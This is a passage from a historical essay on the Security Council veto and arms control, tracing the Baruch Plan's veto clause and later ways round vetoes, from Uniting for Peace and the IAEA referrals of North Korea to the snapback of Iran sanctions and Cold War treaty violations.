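The Americans expected to lose the vote. In his instructions to the American delegation, printed in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative* (1948), the Secretary of State called a Soviet vote in favour "unlikely" and told the delegation only to adjourn and wait for orders if it happened. He wanted the debate finished before July, because Ukraine and then the Soviet Union would hold the Council's presidency for the next two months. The purpose was to show the world that the majority's plan was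 sound and that the Soviet Union had refused it. If the Soviet delegate cast a veto, another member was to propose simply sending the reports to the General Assembly, and the Americans would argue that this was a procedural question and so could not be vetoed.

On 22 June, nine Council members voted for the resolution and two, the Soviet Union and Ukraine, voted against it. It failed because the Soviet Union was a permanent member. In the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948), McNaughton immediately said that the Soviet veto had kept the Council from reaching a decision, and he proposed sending the reports to the Assembly. Gromyko denied that this proposal was merely procedural but abstained, and it passed by nine votes to none.

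This veto blocked a set of recommendations rather than protecting a state that had broken a treaty, since no treaty existed. It showed that a permanent member could stop the Council from endorsing a plan for atomic control, as the Soviets had intended when they made the UNAEC answer to the Council in 1945. But even if the resolution had passed, it would not have required any country to give up a mine or admit an inspector. The United States would still have needed the Soviet Union to sign and ratify a treaty.

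The Soviet side hardly argued about punishment in that debate. Gromyko said that the main task was to prohibit atomic weapons and that the United States was stubbornly opposing this. Dmitry Manuilsky, the Ukrainian delegate, compared the American plan to Chicago butchers answering a ban on slaughtering cattle by insisting that the city first control the ore used to make their knives. He wanted to ban the bomb first and supervise the ban afterwards, whereas the American plan put the ban and the controls into a single treaty.

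The Soviet silence on punishment suggests that by 1948 the clause was not the main obstacle, but this evidence should be discounted somewhat. Demanding a ban on the bomb was much better propaganda than defending the veto, and Stalin had worried in 1946 about how Soviet use of the veto looked. Soviet diplomats therefore had good reason to talk about prohibition even if they cared just as much about punishment.

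### How much did the clause matter?

The veto clause was probably enough on its own to keep the Soviet Union from signing. Soviet diplomats made concessions on inspection and on some majority voting during 1946, but never on sanctions, and softer wording did not change that. The veto also protected the Soviet Union in many disputes unrelated to atomic energy, and Baruch's June speech had left some doubt about whether the exception would be limited to atomic matters.

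The Soviet Union might not have signed even without the demand to waive the veto. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. The American plan would have stopped that programme, or handed it to the Authority, while the United States still had bombs of its own. By the time the United States gave them up, its scientists would have had years of experience that Soviet scientists lacked. Letting the Soviet Union veto its own punishment would have done nothing about this, unless Stalin meant to sign the treaty and then break it.

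Holloway warns that Stalin and Molotov, though they followed the talks closely, did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political advantage from its monopoly, so it made sense to criticise the Baruch Plan while offering a coherent alternative. On Holloway's reading of the cables, the concessions on inspection were at least partly an answer to bad publicity. The sequence of events fits this reading, since Molotov added inspection only after Skobeltsyn had warned that the Soviet position looked weak and the Americans had then attacked its lack of inspection. Stalin's idea of presenting the result as a "Russian-American proposal" also suggests that he was thinking about appearances.

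Holloway quotes Gromyko's verdict from about forty years later: "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb." Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. His opinion is worth having because he was at the talks and knew Stalin, but he gave it after an arms race that made the outcome seem inevitable. The cables Holloway discusses contain no order from Stalin to prevent an agreement, and no sign that he would have stopped the bomb programme if the Americans had not demanded a waiver of the veto.

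The Soviet position may have been less fixed than it looked. Gromyko rejected an autonomous control body in July but accepted majority votes in some cases five months later. If the Americans had dropped the waiver in December, he might have changed his position on ownership too. Nobody tested this, partly because Baruch insisted on the clause. But Soviet diplomats could have accepted international management of the plants on condition that the Council kept its veto, which would clearly have left the clause as the last obstacle. In June 1947 they proposed national ownership instead. A draft directive to Soviet delegates in November 1948 still stated that quotas for atomic production were useless without a ban on the weapons.

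The veto clause therefore looks like one of several reasons, each enough on its own, for the Soviet refusal, and not the most important. The Soviet bomb programme and the objection to foreign control of Soviet plants mattered more, because both would have remained even if Baruch had never mentioned punishment. The dispute over when the United States would disarm would have remained too.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the Soviet Union had a 4 per cent chance of signing without the veto clause and a 1 per cent chance with it. Baruch's critics would then have been right that the clause did serious damage, because it cut the chance of a signature by three quarters. But even without it, the talks would have had a 96 per cent chance of failing.

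## How have later agreements tried to get round a veto?

Baruch's waiver was the first attempt to stop a veto from protecting a state that had broken an arms agreement. He meant it to bind the violator's friends as well as the violator, and those friends have often been the obstacle since. North Korea, Syria and Iran have no veto, but each has had at least one permanent member willing to veto on its behalf. Other governments have tried several ways round this, but none made a permanent member give up its vote.

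The Security Council can give orders that every UN member must obey, and it can publicise a violation by investigating it and officially condemning it. Governments have found it much easier to replace this publicity than the Council's power to give binding orders.

### Uniting for Peace

Dean Acheson, who had dismissed talk of enforcement as "paper talk" in 1946, promoted the next attempt to get round the veto. By 1950 he was Secretary of State and American troops were fighting in Korea. The Council had been able to recommend help for South Korea that June only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings in a dispute over China's seat. After the delegate returned in August, the Council could do little more. In September Acheson took a proposal to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 3 November as the Uniting for Peace resolution.

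The Uniting for Peace procedure applies when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Security Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. Any seven members of the Council (now nine), or a majority of all UN members, can then call the General Assembly into emergency session within twenty-four hours. No permanent member can veto the call. The Assembly can recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

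In the preamble to *Uniting for peace* (1950), the UN General Assembly reasoned that the Security Council's failure did not relieve the Assembly of its own responsibilities under the Charter. The Assembly also wanted observers who could "ascertain the facts and expose aggressors", and armed forces that members could use together. Members voted 52 to 5 in favour of one part of the resolution, with 1 abstention, but few governments set troops aside for joint use.

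A test came soon, when Chinese troops entered the Korean War. China's new Communist government did not hold the Chinese seat on the Council and so had no veto, but its ally, the Soviet Union, vetoed a resolution calling for the troops to withdraw. In February 1951 the Assembly found that China had engaged in aggression, and in May it recommended an embargo on arms, oil and other strategic goods. The United States had already cut off its trade with China. The Soviet Union denied that the Assembly had any right to act and went on supplying China, and the war lasted until 1953.

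The Uniting for Peace resolution replaced the publicity of a Council decision but not its orders, because under the Charter the Assembly can only recommend measures such as an embargo. A recommendation can still make it easier for a hesitant government to join an embargo, by giving it something to cite to its parliament and exporters. But other countries remain free to take over the lost trade. Acheson had said in 1946 that the decision to act would always lie with individual governments, and the resolution he devised left it with them.

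The Uniting for Peace procedure also depended on who had a majority in the General Assembly. In 1950 that was the United States and its friends, so the Soviet Union had the same reason to object as it had to Baruch's clause. The majority changed as former colonies joined the UN. In 1997, after two American vetoes had blocked resolutions on Israeli settlement building in East Jerusalem, other states used the procedure to call an emergency session. The Assembly later asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion on the barrier Israel was building in the West Bank. In 2004 the Court advised that the barrier's route through occupied territory was illegal, but Israel kept the barrier.

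### Referral and North Korea

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but does not own them. If its inspectors find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, they report to the director general, who takes the matter to the board of governors. The board now has thirty-five member states, none with a veto, and can declare the state non-compliant and refer it to the Security Council.

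An IAEA referral does not change the Security Council's voting rule, whereas the certificate from Baruch's Authority would have. The Agency can stop its own technical help to an offender, but only the Council can decide on stronger measures.

The board first referred North Korea in April 1993, after the government refused inspectors access to two sites and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China opposed sanctions, and the Council only urged North Korea to cooperate. An agreement with the United States froze the known plutonium programme from 1994 but collapsed in 2002. The board referred North Korea again in February 2003, and the Council again imposed no sanctions. The Council first ordered sanctions on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

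The Board of Consultants had hoped for a year's warning. In North Korea's case, the Council had more than thirteen years between the first referral and the first nuclear test, though the country's 1994 agreement with the United States accounts for some of the delay. The inspectors warned the Council in time, but its permanent members did not agree on penalties until after the test.

The Council, with Russia voting in favour, passed one sanctions resolution after another against North Korea until 2017. CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024), a commentary from a Washington research institute, calls the result the most robust sanctions regime in history. In 2009 the Council created a panel of experts to investigate how well countries were applying the sanctions. The Secretary-General appointed the panel's members, and by 2024 it had eight, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North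 Korean Sanctions Panel*.

The sanctions had no end date, so lifting them required a new Security Council decision, which any permanent member could veto. The panel's mandate, however, had to be renewed about once a year, and any permanent member could veto the renewal.

Russia used that opportunity on 28 March 2024, when it vetoed a draft resolution that would have extended the panel's mandate to 30 April 2025, according to the United Nations record. Thirteen members voted for the draft and China abstained. The sanctions themselves stayed in force (Associated Press, 2024). Russia had wanted the Council to make those subject to yearly renewal too, which would have let Russia end them with a veto.

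Russia had its own interest in ending the panel. The United States and its allies accused it of buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, in breach of sanctions it had voted for. Russia and North Korea denied this. In a joint statement published by Japan's Mission to the UN (2024), five governments called the veto an attempt to silence investigations into violations by North Korea "and by Russia itself". Dawn quoted the South Korean ambassador, who compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught.

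In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. A veto cannot close the team, and Russia and China, which are not members, cannot soften its findings. But the old UN panel had included a Russian and a Chinese expert, so its conclusions were harder to dismiss as one side's case. The new team provides some of the publicity that the panel did. The sanctions remain legally binding under the Council's decisions of 2006 to 2017, which Russia helped to pass and cannot repeal by itself.

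### Naming the culprit in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and the Security Council adopted a resolution on destroying its chemical weapons. The resolution committed the Council to imposing measures under Chapter VII if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons again. This resembled the advance commitment to punish that Baruch had wanted, except that the resolution did not specify the measures, so the Council would need another vote to choose them. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a draft that would have imposed sanctions. The other members could use the earlier commitment as a good argument for sanctions, but it did not allow them to override the veto. An unspecified penalty under Baruch's plan would have had much the same problem.

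By then the dispute was also about who could say what had happened. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, had a fact-finding mission in Syria that could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them (UN News, 2018). So in 2015 the Council had created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, its investigators confirmed most of the mission's reports and usually blamed the Syrian military. They also held Syria responsible for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

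The Mechanism's mandate had a time limit, like the North Korea panel's. In October and November 2017, Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the mandate, and the investigation ended.

Its supporters then took the task to the members of the convention, none of whom has a veto. Sanders-Zakre (2018) reported in *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* that Britain and eleven other countries asked for a special session in May 2018, and that more than sixty-four members approved the request. On 27 June the session adopted a British draft that gave the OPCW the power to name the culprits. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the members defeated five amendments before passing the draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions.

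The British draft needed two thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, and it got 77 per cent. But only 62 per cent of the governments taking part voted for it, so it would have failed if abstentions had counted.

Syria's representative objected in *Explanation of Vote* (Al-Sabbagh, 2018) that the decision was politicised and had no legal basis in the convention. The objection had substance. In the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the members themselves recalled that the Security Council had primary responsibility for peace and security, so critics could argue that the members were taking over work the Council had declined to continue. Still, an organisation set up to enforce a ban on chemical weapons is probably entitled to say who broke it, particularly since the decision did not claim any power to impose UN sanctions. That November, Russia and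 China put forward a proposal apparently aimed at obstructing the new investigators, but it failed, as Al-Bab's *Syria chemical attacks* (2018) reported.

In April 2020 the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. A year later the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. The suspension was a modest example of what Evatt had suggested in 1946, that a control body should use penalties of its own that did not need a Council vote. It had little effect on Bashar al-Assad's government, which was fighting for survival with Russian help and fell in December 2024 because rebels defeated its army.

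Another attempt concerned punishing individuals, which Baruch had wanted to do on the Nuremberg principle. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a proposal to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court. In December 2016 the General Assembly instead set up a body to collect and preserve evidence for future trials. It could prepare cases but could not arrest or try anyone.

After Russia stopped the investigation, the OPCW's members revived it in a lasting form that no single state could end. They could again publicize its findings, but the power to order sanctions stayed with the Security Council, where Russia could still veto them.

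### Snapback

The nuclear agreement with Iran contained the only device of the period that affected the Security Council's power. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to ease sanctions. The Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which provided for ending six earlier resolutions on Iran as long as they could be restored through a procedure called snapback.

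A state taking part in the deal starts the procedure by notifying the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" of the commitments. The state does not need a ruling from the IAEA. The Council then has thirty days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one, the Council's president must. Unless the Council adopts it, the old sanctions return at the end of the thirtieth day.

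A permanent member can normally protect an accused state by vetoing sanctions. Under snapback, sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them off, so a permanent member that accuses the state can restore them by vetoing the resolution. If the United States alone voted against continuing sanctions relief, the sanctions would return even if the other fourteen members voted for it.

The snapback rule for UN sanctions on Iran solves the legal problem that Baruch's delegation never overcame, because it leaves Article 27 unchanged and counts every vote as the Charter requires. Russia and China had voted for the original sanctions and then for the rule that could restore them, so they had consented in advance. The six old resolutions had also already set the penalties, so the Council did not have to choose any during the crisis. The rule could hardly work against a permanent member, which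 would first have to vote for sanctions on itself.

The snapback procedure for restoring UN sanctions under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal has a serious weakness as a form of justice, because the accuser also decides when to punish. Baruch's Authority would have had to find a violation first. In August 2020 the United States, which had left the deal two years earlier, tried to start the procedure. Most of the Security Council's members replied that it was no longer a participant, and the Council's president took no action. Even an automatic penalty therefore depends on whether other governments accept that it was validly triggered.

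France, Germany and Britain sent their own notice on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the procedure was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October. At the Council's meeting on 19 September, summarised in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, the French representative argued that Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal since 2019 and had restricted inspections. The British representative said the three had offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns over its uranium stockpile and returned seriously to negotiations. By their account, they had used the threat of snapback to bargain before carrying it out.

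The draft that the Council voted on that day came from its South Korean president and would have kept the sanctions lifted. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reported that it got only four of the nine votes it needed, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan. Nine members opposed it. A week later, according to the United Nations' *UN / IRAN SANCTIONS VOTE*, China and Russia proposed extending the relief for six months and lost by the same count. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* lists the same countries on each side. The sanctions came back on 27 September.

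No one needed a veto to restore the sanctions, since both drafts fell well short of the nine votes required. But the reversed vote still decided the outcome. If the same nine members had voted for a new sanctions resolution and the same four against, Russia and China would have vetoed it.

### Sanctions that two great powers do not recognise

Russia and China did not accept the result. At the meeting on 19 September, Russia's representative called the three European states "chronic violators" of the deal and said they had no legal or procedural grounds for snapback. China's representative blamed the United States for leaving the deal and said US "maximum pressure" had left Iran no choice but to reduce its compliance. Iran's ambassador told reporters that his country recognised "no obligation to implement" the outcome, according to the United Nations' *UN / IRAN SNAPBACK*.

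The Chinese complaint is partly fair, because the United States had brought back its own sanctions while Iran was still largely keeping to the limits. It is less convincing legally. The British representative pointed out that the procedure required only a participant's notification, and France, Germany and Britain, unlike the United States in 2020, had never left the deal. Russia later argued that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025, ending the Council's consideration of the matter, but that argument works only if the snapback three weeks earlier was invalid.

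The restored resolutions included a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to monitor them. Guterres, the Secretary-General, proposed members for the panel, but the Council could appoint them only by consensus, which the disagreement prevented. For a year, therefore, the panel existed in law but had no experts, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. By August 2026 the Council's members had also not agreed who would lead its committees that year. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, attributed this to the sanctions dispute.

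In June 2026 eight governments, including France, the United States, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, called on all UN members to apply the restored sanctions on Iran, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). On 9 September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. Kossaify (2026) noted in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that this was the first such referral in twenty years. After the 2006 referral, the permanent members agreed on sanctions within the year. This time Russia and China opposed even reviving the sanctions committee, as Massoud (2026) reported the next day in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*.

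The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September 2026, and the United States proposed renewing it for a year. Eleven members voted for the proposal on 17 September, but Russia and China vetoed it.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keep sanctions lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 | Fails; sanctions due to return |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend relief for six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Fails; sanctions return the next day |
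| 17 September 2026 | Renew the expert panel | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed; monitoring mandate ends |

The negotiators of 2015 arranged the vote so that a veto could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they did not protect the panel that helped apply them in the same way. The panel came back with a one-year mandate, so, like the North Korea panel, it could be ended by a veto on its renewal. The negotiators could have avoided this by making the restored panel permanent, but Russia and China might then have refused the whole arrangement, and a permanent panel would still have needed experts whom both countries were willing to approve.

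After the veto, the American delegate said the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). France said it would study ways to enforce the sanctions, and one possibility was to copy the monitoring team for North Korea. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported that the United States would concentrate on appointing a chair for the sanctions committee and updating its list of targets. Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that by 1 October the United States was also pressing for a new multilateral monitoring body.

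Snapback restored the Council's power in law. The sanctions freeze Iranian assets, halt arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, and Britain maintains that they bind every UN member. A government that accepts this has a legal duty to apply them, which a General Assembly recommendation could not have created. But Russia and China, the states most able to help Iran, deny that this duty exists, and the Council cannot punish them for ignoring the sanctions.

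Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, two months before the European notice. They went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, five months after the sanctions returned. None of the restored resolutions authorised the war. The Associated Press reported that it had reached a stalemate by mid-September. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) notes that vetoes had blocked Council resolutions meant to end it.

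The sanctions had been back for only five months when the war began, and the countries that attacked had already used force before anyone invoked snapback. It would therefore be too harsh to blame snapback for causing the war or failing to prevent it. But Iran did not return to compliance. The IAEA had put its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade, at 440.9 kilograms. Since the strikes of June 2025, inspectors have been unable to verify how much is left. In Newsroom America's *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026), the British ambassador said the inspectors could not establish where the stock was and that Iran was keeping them out of key facilities. Snapback had restored the sanctions without a vote, but the Council still lacked the information and cooperation it needed.

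### A debate after every veto

The most recent attempt, which is also the most modest, requires the General Assembly to meet after any Security Council veto. Liechtenstein had been preparing the proposal to make vetoes politically harder to use, and brought it forward after Russia vetoed a resolution on Ukraine the day after invading in February 2022. Eighty-three states sponsored it, according to UN Geneva's *UN General Assembly mandates meeting in wake of any Security Council veto* (2022), and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 April.

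The UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022) requires the Assembly's president to call a meeting within ten working days of any veto. Nobody has to request the meeting or win a vote to hold it, as they would have to for an emergency session under Uniting for Peace. The Assembly invites the Security Council to send a special report beforehand, and the states that cast the veto get priority in the speaking order. The Assembly does not have to recommend anything at the end.

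The first of these debates took place on 8 June 2022, as Arrocha Olabuenaga (2023), a legal adviser at Mexico's mission to the UN, records. Russia and China had vetoed further sanctions on North Korea. They had to explain themselves to the whole membership, but the sanctions were still not adopted, and less than two years later Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel monitoring existing sanctions. The rule may have made some permanent members hesitate over other vetoes, but this is hard to check because governments seldom announce that they have decided against a veto.

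The Assembly held its debate on the Iran panel on 1 October 2026, ten working days after the veto and five days after the panel's mandate had run out. China's deputy representative said his country had acted to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong", and blamed the American withdrawal from the deal and two rounds of strikes on Iran. The European Union's delegate said that no state should prevent the Council from functioning. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, conceded that the debates "cannot substitute" for effective action by the Council, and was to send the Council a summary of the speeches.

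## What has happened when the violator itself held a veto?

Baruch's hardest case was a treaty violation by a great power, and there have been several since. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme despite a ban it had helped to write, and built a radar that a missile treaty forbade. The United States later accused Russia of breaking agreements on missiles, nuclear arsenals and chemical weapons, and Russia accused the United States of breaking the biological weapons ban. The Security Council punished nobody in any of these disputes, and hardly anyone asked it to. The Soviet Union gave up the radar because the United States would not conclude another treaty until it did. The other breaches continued, or ended when the treaty did.

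### A ban without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Britain's draft included on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed it, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's 2014 submission to Congress. Goldblat (1997) explains in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that the negotiators thought this was safe because biological weapons were unpredictable and of limited use in combat, so a state that cheated seemed to have little to gain.

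Under Article VI, a state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, supplying "all possible evidence". All parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but the Council doesn't have to start one. One suggestion during the negotiations was that the permanent members waive their veto over investigations, but Goldblat records that it was not accepted. This waiver would have been far narrower than the one Baruch wanted, since the permanent members would have kept their veto over punishment. In April 1972 Poland, Britain and Yugoslavia proposed that the Council at least declare itself ready to take "all necessary measures for the investigation of a complaint" (Kulaga, Crowe and Mojsov (1972), in *Letter dated 25 April 1972*). Their draft didn't mention the veto, and the Council never adopted it.

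The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological programme a few months earlier, at the end of 1971. Leitenberg describes forty to fifty facilities, many of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Some were reserve factories that together could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

In 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. The United States accused the Soviet Union of a breach the following March, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Washington pursued the matter in bilateral talks and never filed an Article VI complaint, which the Soviet Union could have vetoed.

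In 1981 the Americans also accused the Soviet Union of involvement in spraying a toxic "yellow rain" over Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Scientists later found that the yellow substance was largely the excrement of wild honeybees. The earlier accusation was right and this one was probably wrong, but few outsiders could have known that at the time. This is a problem for Baruch's demand for immediate and certain punishment, because a trusted body would first have had to establish the facts.

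Proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the Biopreparat institutes, who defected to Britain in October 1989. The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow the following May. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal papers showing that Soviet officials decided to keep concealing the programme. By Leitenberg's count, American and British leaders and diplomats had raised it as many as fifteen times by July 1991, but Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, kept denying it.

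Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted the breach in 1992 under American pressure and promised to end the programme. That September Russia agreed to let American and British experts into its military laboratories, but talks on the visits collapsed in 1996. American and European aid for converting the Biopreparat and agricultural sites achieved more. It gave outsiders access to the sites, and Leitenberg thinks they moved to legitimate civilian work. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

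American officials first reported the Soviet breach to Congress in January 1984. In 2025, the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* still concluded that Russia had an offensive programme and had "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. Russia denies this. The public version of the report contains little that an outsider could check beyond renovations at a military institute near Moscow. The United States held no talks with Russia about the matter in 2024, but imposed sanctions on several Russian military bodies and companies.

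### Russia's complaint against the United States

No state used Article VI until October 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, traces the charge to a Russian disinformation campaign about ten years old, which Moscow stepped up after invading Ukraine. Russia had already put its case to a special meeting of the convention's members in September. Eighty-nine states attended and did not agree on a conclusion.

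Russia then asked the Council to set up a commission of its fifteen members, which would report by 30 November. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022) records the vote on 2 November. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten elected members abstained. Mexico's delegate said that Russia had not supplied the evidence Article VI requires, and that twenty-eight days was too short for an investigation. Norway's delegate, Heimerback (2022), said her country abstained to protect future requests made in good faith.

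The draft needed nine votes and got two, so it would have failed even if no country had a veto. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants the permanent members to give up their veto over investigations, because it suggests that a majority can turn down a weak accusation. But the ten elected members abstained rather than voting no, and a better-prepared false charge might have won more votes.

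A party to a dispute must abstain from Council decisions under Chapter VI. That rule could have applied here, because a decision to investigate would normally fall under that chapter. Britain and France followed the rule in February 1946, in a dispute over their troops in Syria and Lebanon, but Council members have almost entirely ignored it since 1960. In 2022 both the accuser and the accused voted. Even if the United States had abstained, Britain or France could have vetoed the investigation on its behalf, and Baruch's waiver would have forbidden such a veto.

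India and Brazil called in the debate for a binding verification system. The United States had rejected a 2001 draft of one. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes American opposition to concern about companies' proprietary information. So Russia is not the only reason the convention still has no inspectors.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build large early-warning radars only on their borders, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could help to direct interceptors. The Soviet Union began building one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 465 miles from the nearest border. Two former Soviet experts, cited in Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), said the main reason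 was cost, because a permitted site in the far north had terrible weather and no infrastructure.

American satellites spotted the radar in 1983. It was thirty storeys high and years from completion, so the Americans had plenty of warning. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. Even prominent American supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan, rejected that explanation. By December 1986, a Soviet official had conceded in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty.

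In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the U.S. government said it could not conclude START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, while the radar existed, even if construction stopped. It also threatened to declare a "material breach", which in treaty law would have entitled it to suspend or end the ABM Treaty.

The Soviet Union offered to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar if the United States promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for a fixed period, and later proposed turning the site into an international space centre. American officials were willing to help the Soviet government save face. The U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memorandum to Secretary of State George Shultz, suggested letting the Soviets salvage some of their investment and issuing a joint statement on the treaty.

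In September 1989 Gorbachev told President George H. W. Bush that he would take the radar down without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reported. He argued that dismantling it would save the treaty and open the way to START. Demolition had begun by May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

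This is the clearest case of a permanent member reversing a violation under pressure, and the pressure came from withholding something it wanted. The circumstances were unusually favorable. Gorbachev badly wanted START, and the radar had never operated, so he lost little beyond money and embarrassment by giving it up. The Americans also risked losing a treaty they wanted themselves.

The same Soviet government was hiding its biological programme at the time. On 1 August 1990, nine months after admitting the radar violation, Shevardnadze met James Baker, the American Secretary of State, with talking points that read "We have no biological weapons". The Security Council did nothing in either case, so the veto can't explain why Moscow yielded on the radar but lied about the laboratories.

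The Americans held up START over the radar but not over the biological programme. Bush signed the treaty in July 1991 while Gorbachev was still denying that the programme existed. The Americans also made their early protests in private. Hoffman notes that when Bush met Gorbachev in December 1989, the pressing issues included the future of Germany and Gorbachev's weakening position, and Bush did not raise the defector's reports. He probably thought that a public quarrel would do more harm than good. A tougher policy might have worked, but satellites could not confirm that a laboratory had stopped growing anthrax, as they could confirm that a radar had come down.

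### Withdrawing from the missile treaty

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile within the banned range. Russia replied that the missile could not fly that far. The Obama and Trump administrations both rejected this, but neither persuaded Russia to give the missile up. In 2017, when Russia was already deploying the missile, the United States restricted exports to two Russian companies involved in the project.

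In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and Russia suspended its own participation. The treaty ended that August. Russia kept the missile that the United States had called a violation, and the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of its own within weeks.

Ending a treaty punishes a violator only if the violator values the treaty. Krepon suspected that Russia no longer did. In an assessment he called speculative, he argued that Russian generals had always resented Gorbachev's concessions and wanted the missiles back. If he was right, the American withdrawal gave them what they wanted and let Moscow share the blame with Washington. In the earlier model, the violator's loss from being caught, *L*, would have been close to zero.

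The United States still had a respectable argument for leaving the treaty. It was obeying a limit that it believed Russia was ignoring, and China, which had never joined, had a large force of the missiles the treaty covered. Withdrawal ended that disadvantage but did not enforce the treaty.

The case also supports John Hancock's concern in April 1946 that governments would fail to act on a warning. Five years passed between the public accusation and the American notice of withdrawal, far longer than the year Lilienthal's Board had counted on, and in that time the United States mostly issued protests.

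### New START and reciprocity

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries inspected each other's bases and exchanged data. A joint commission handled disputes and could decide only by consensus, so each country in effect had a veto there, as it did in the Security Council.

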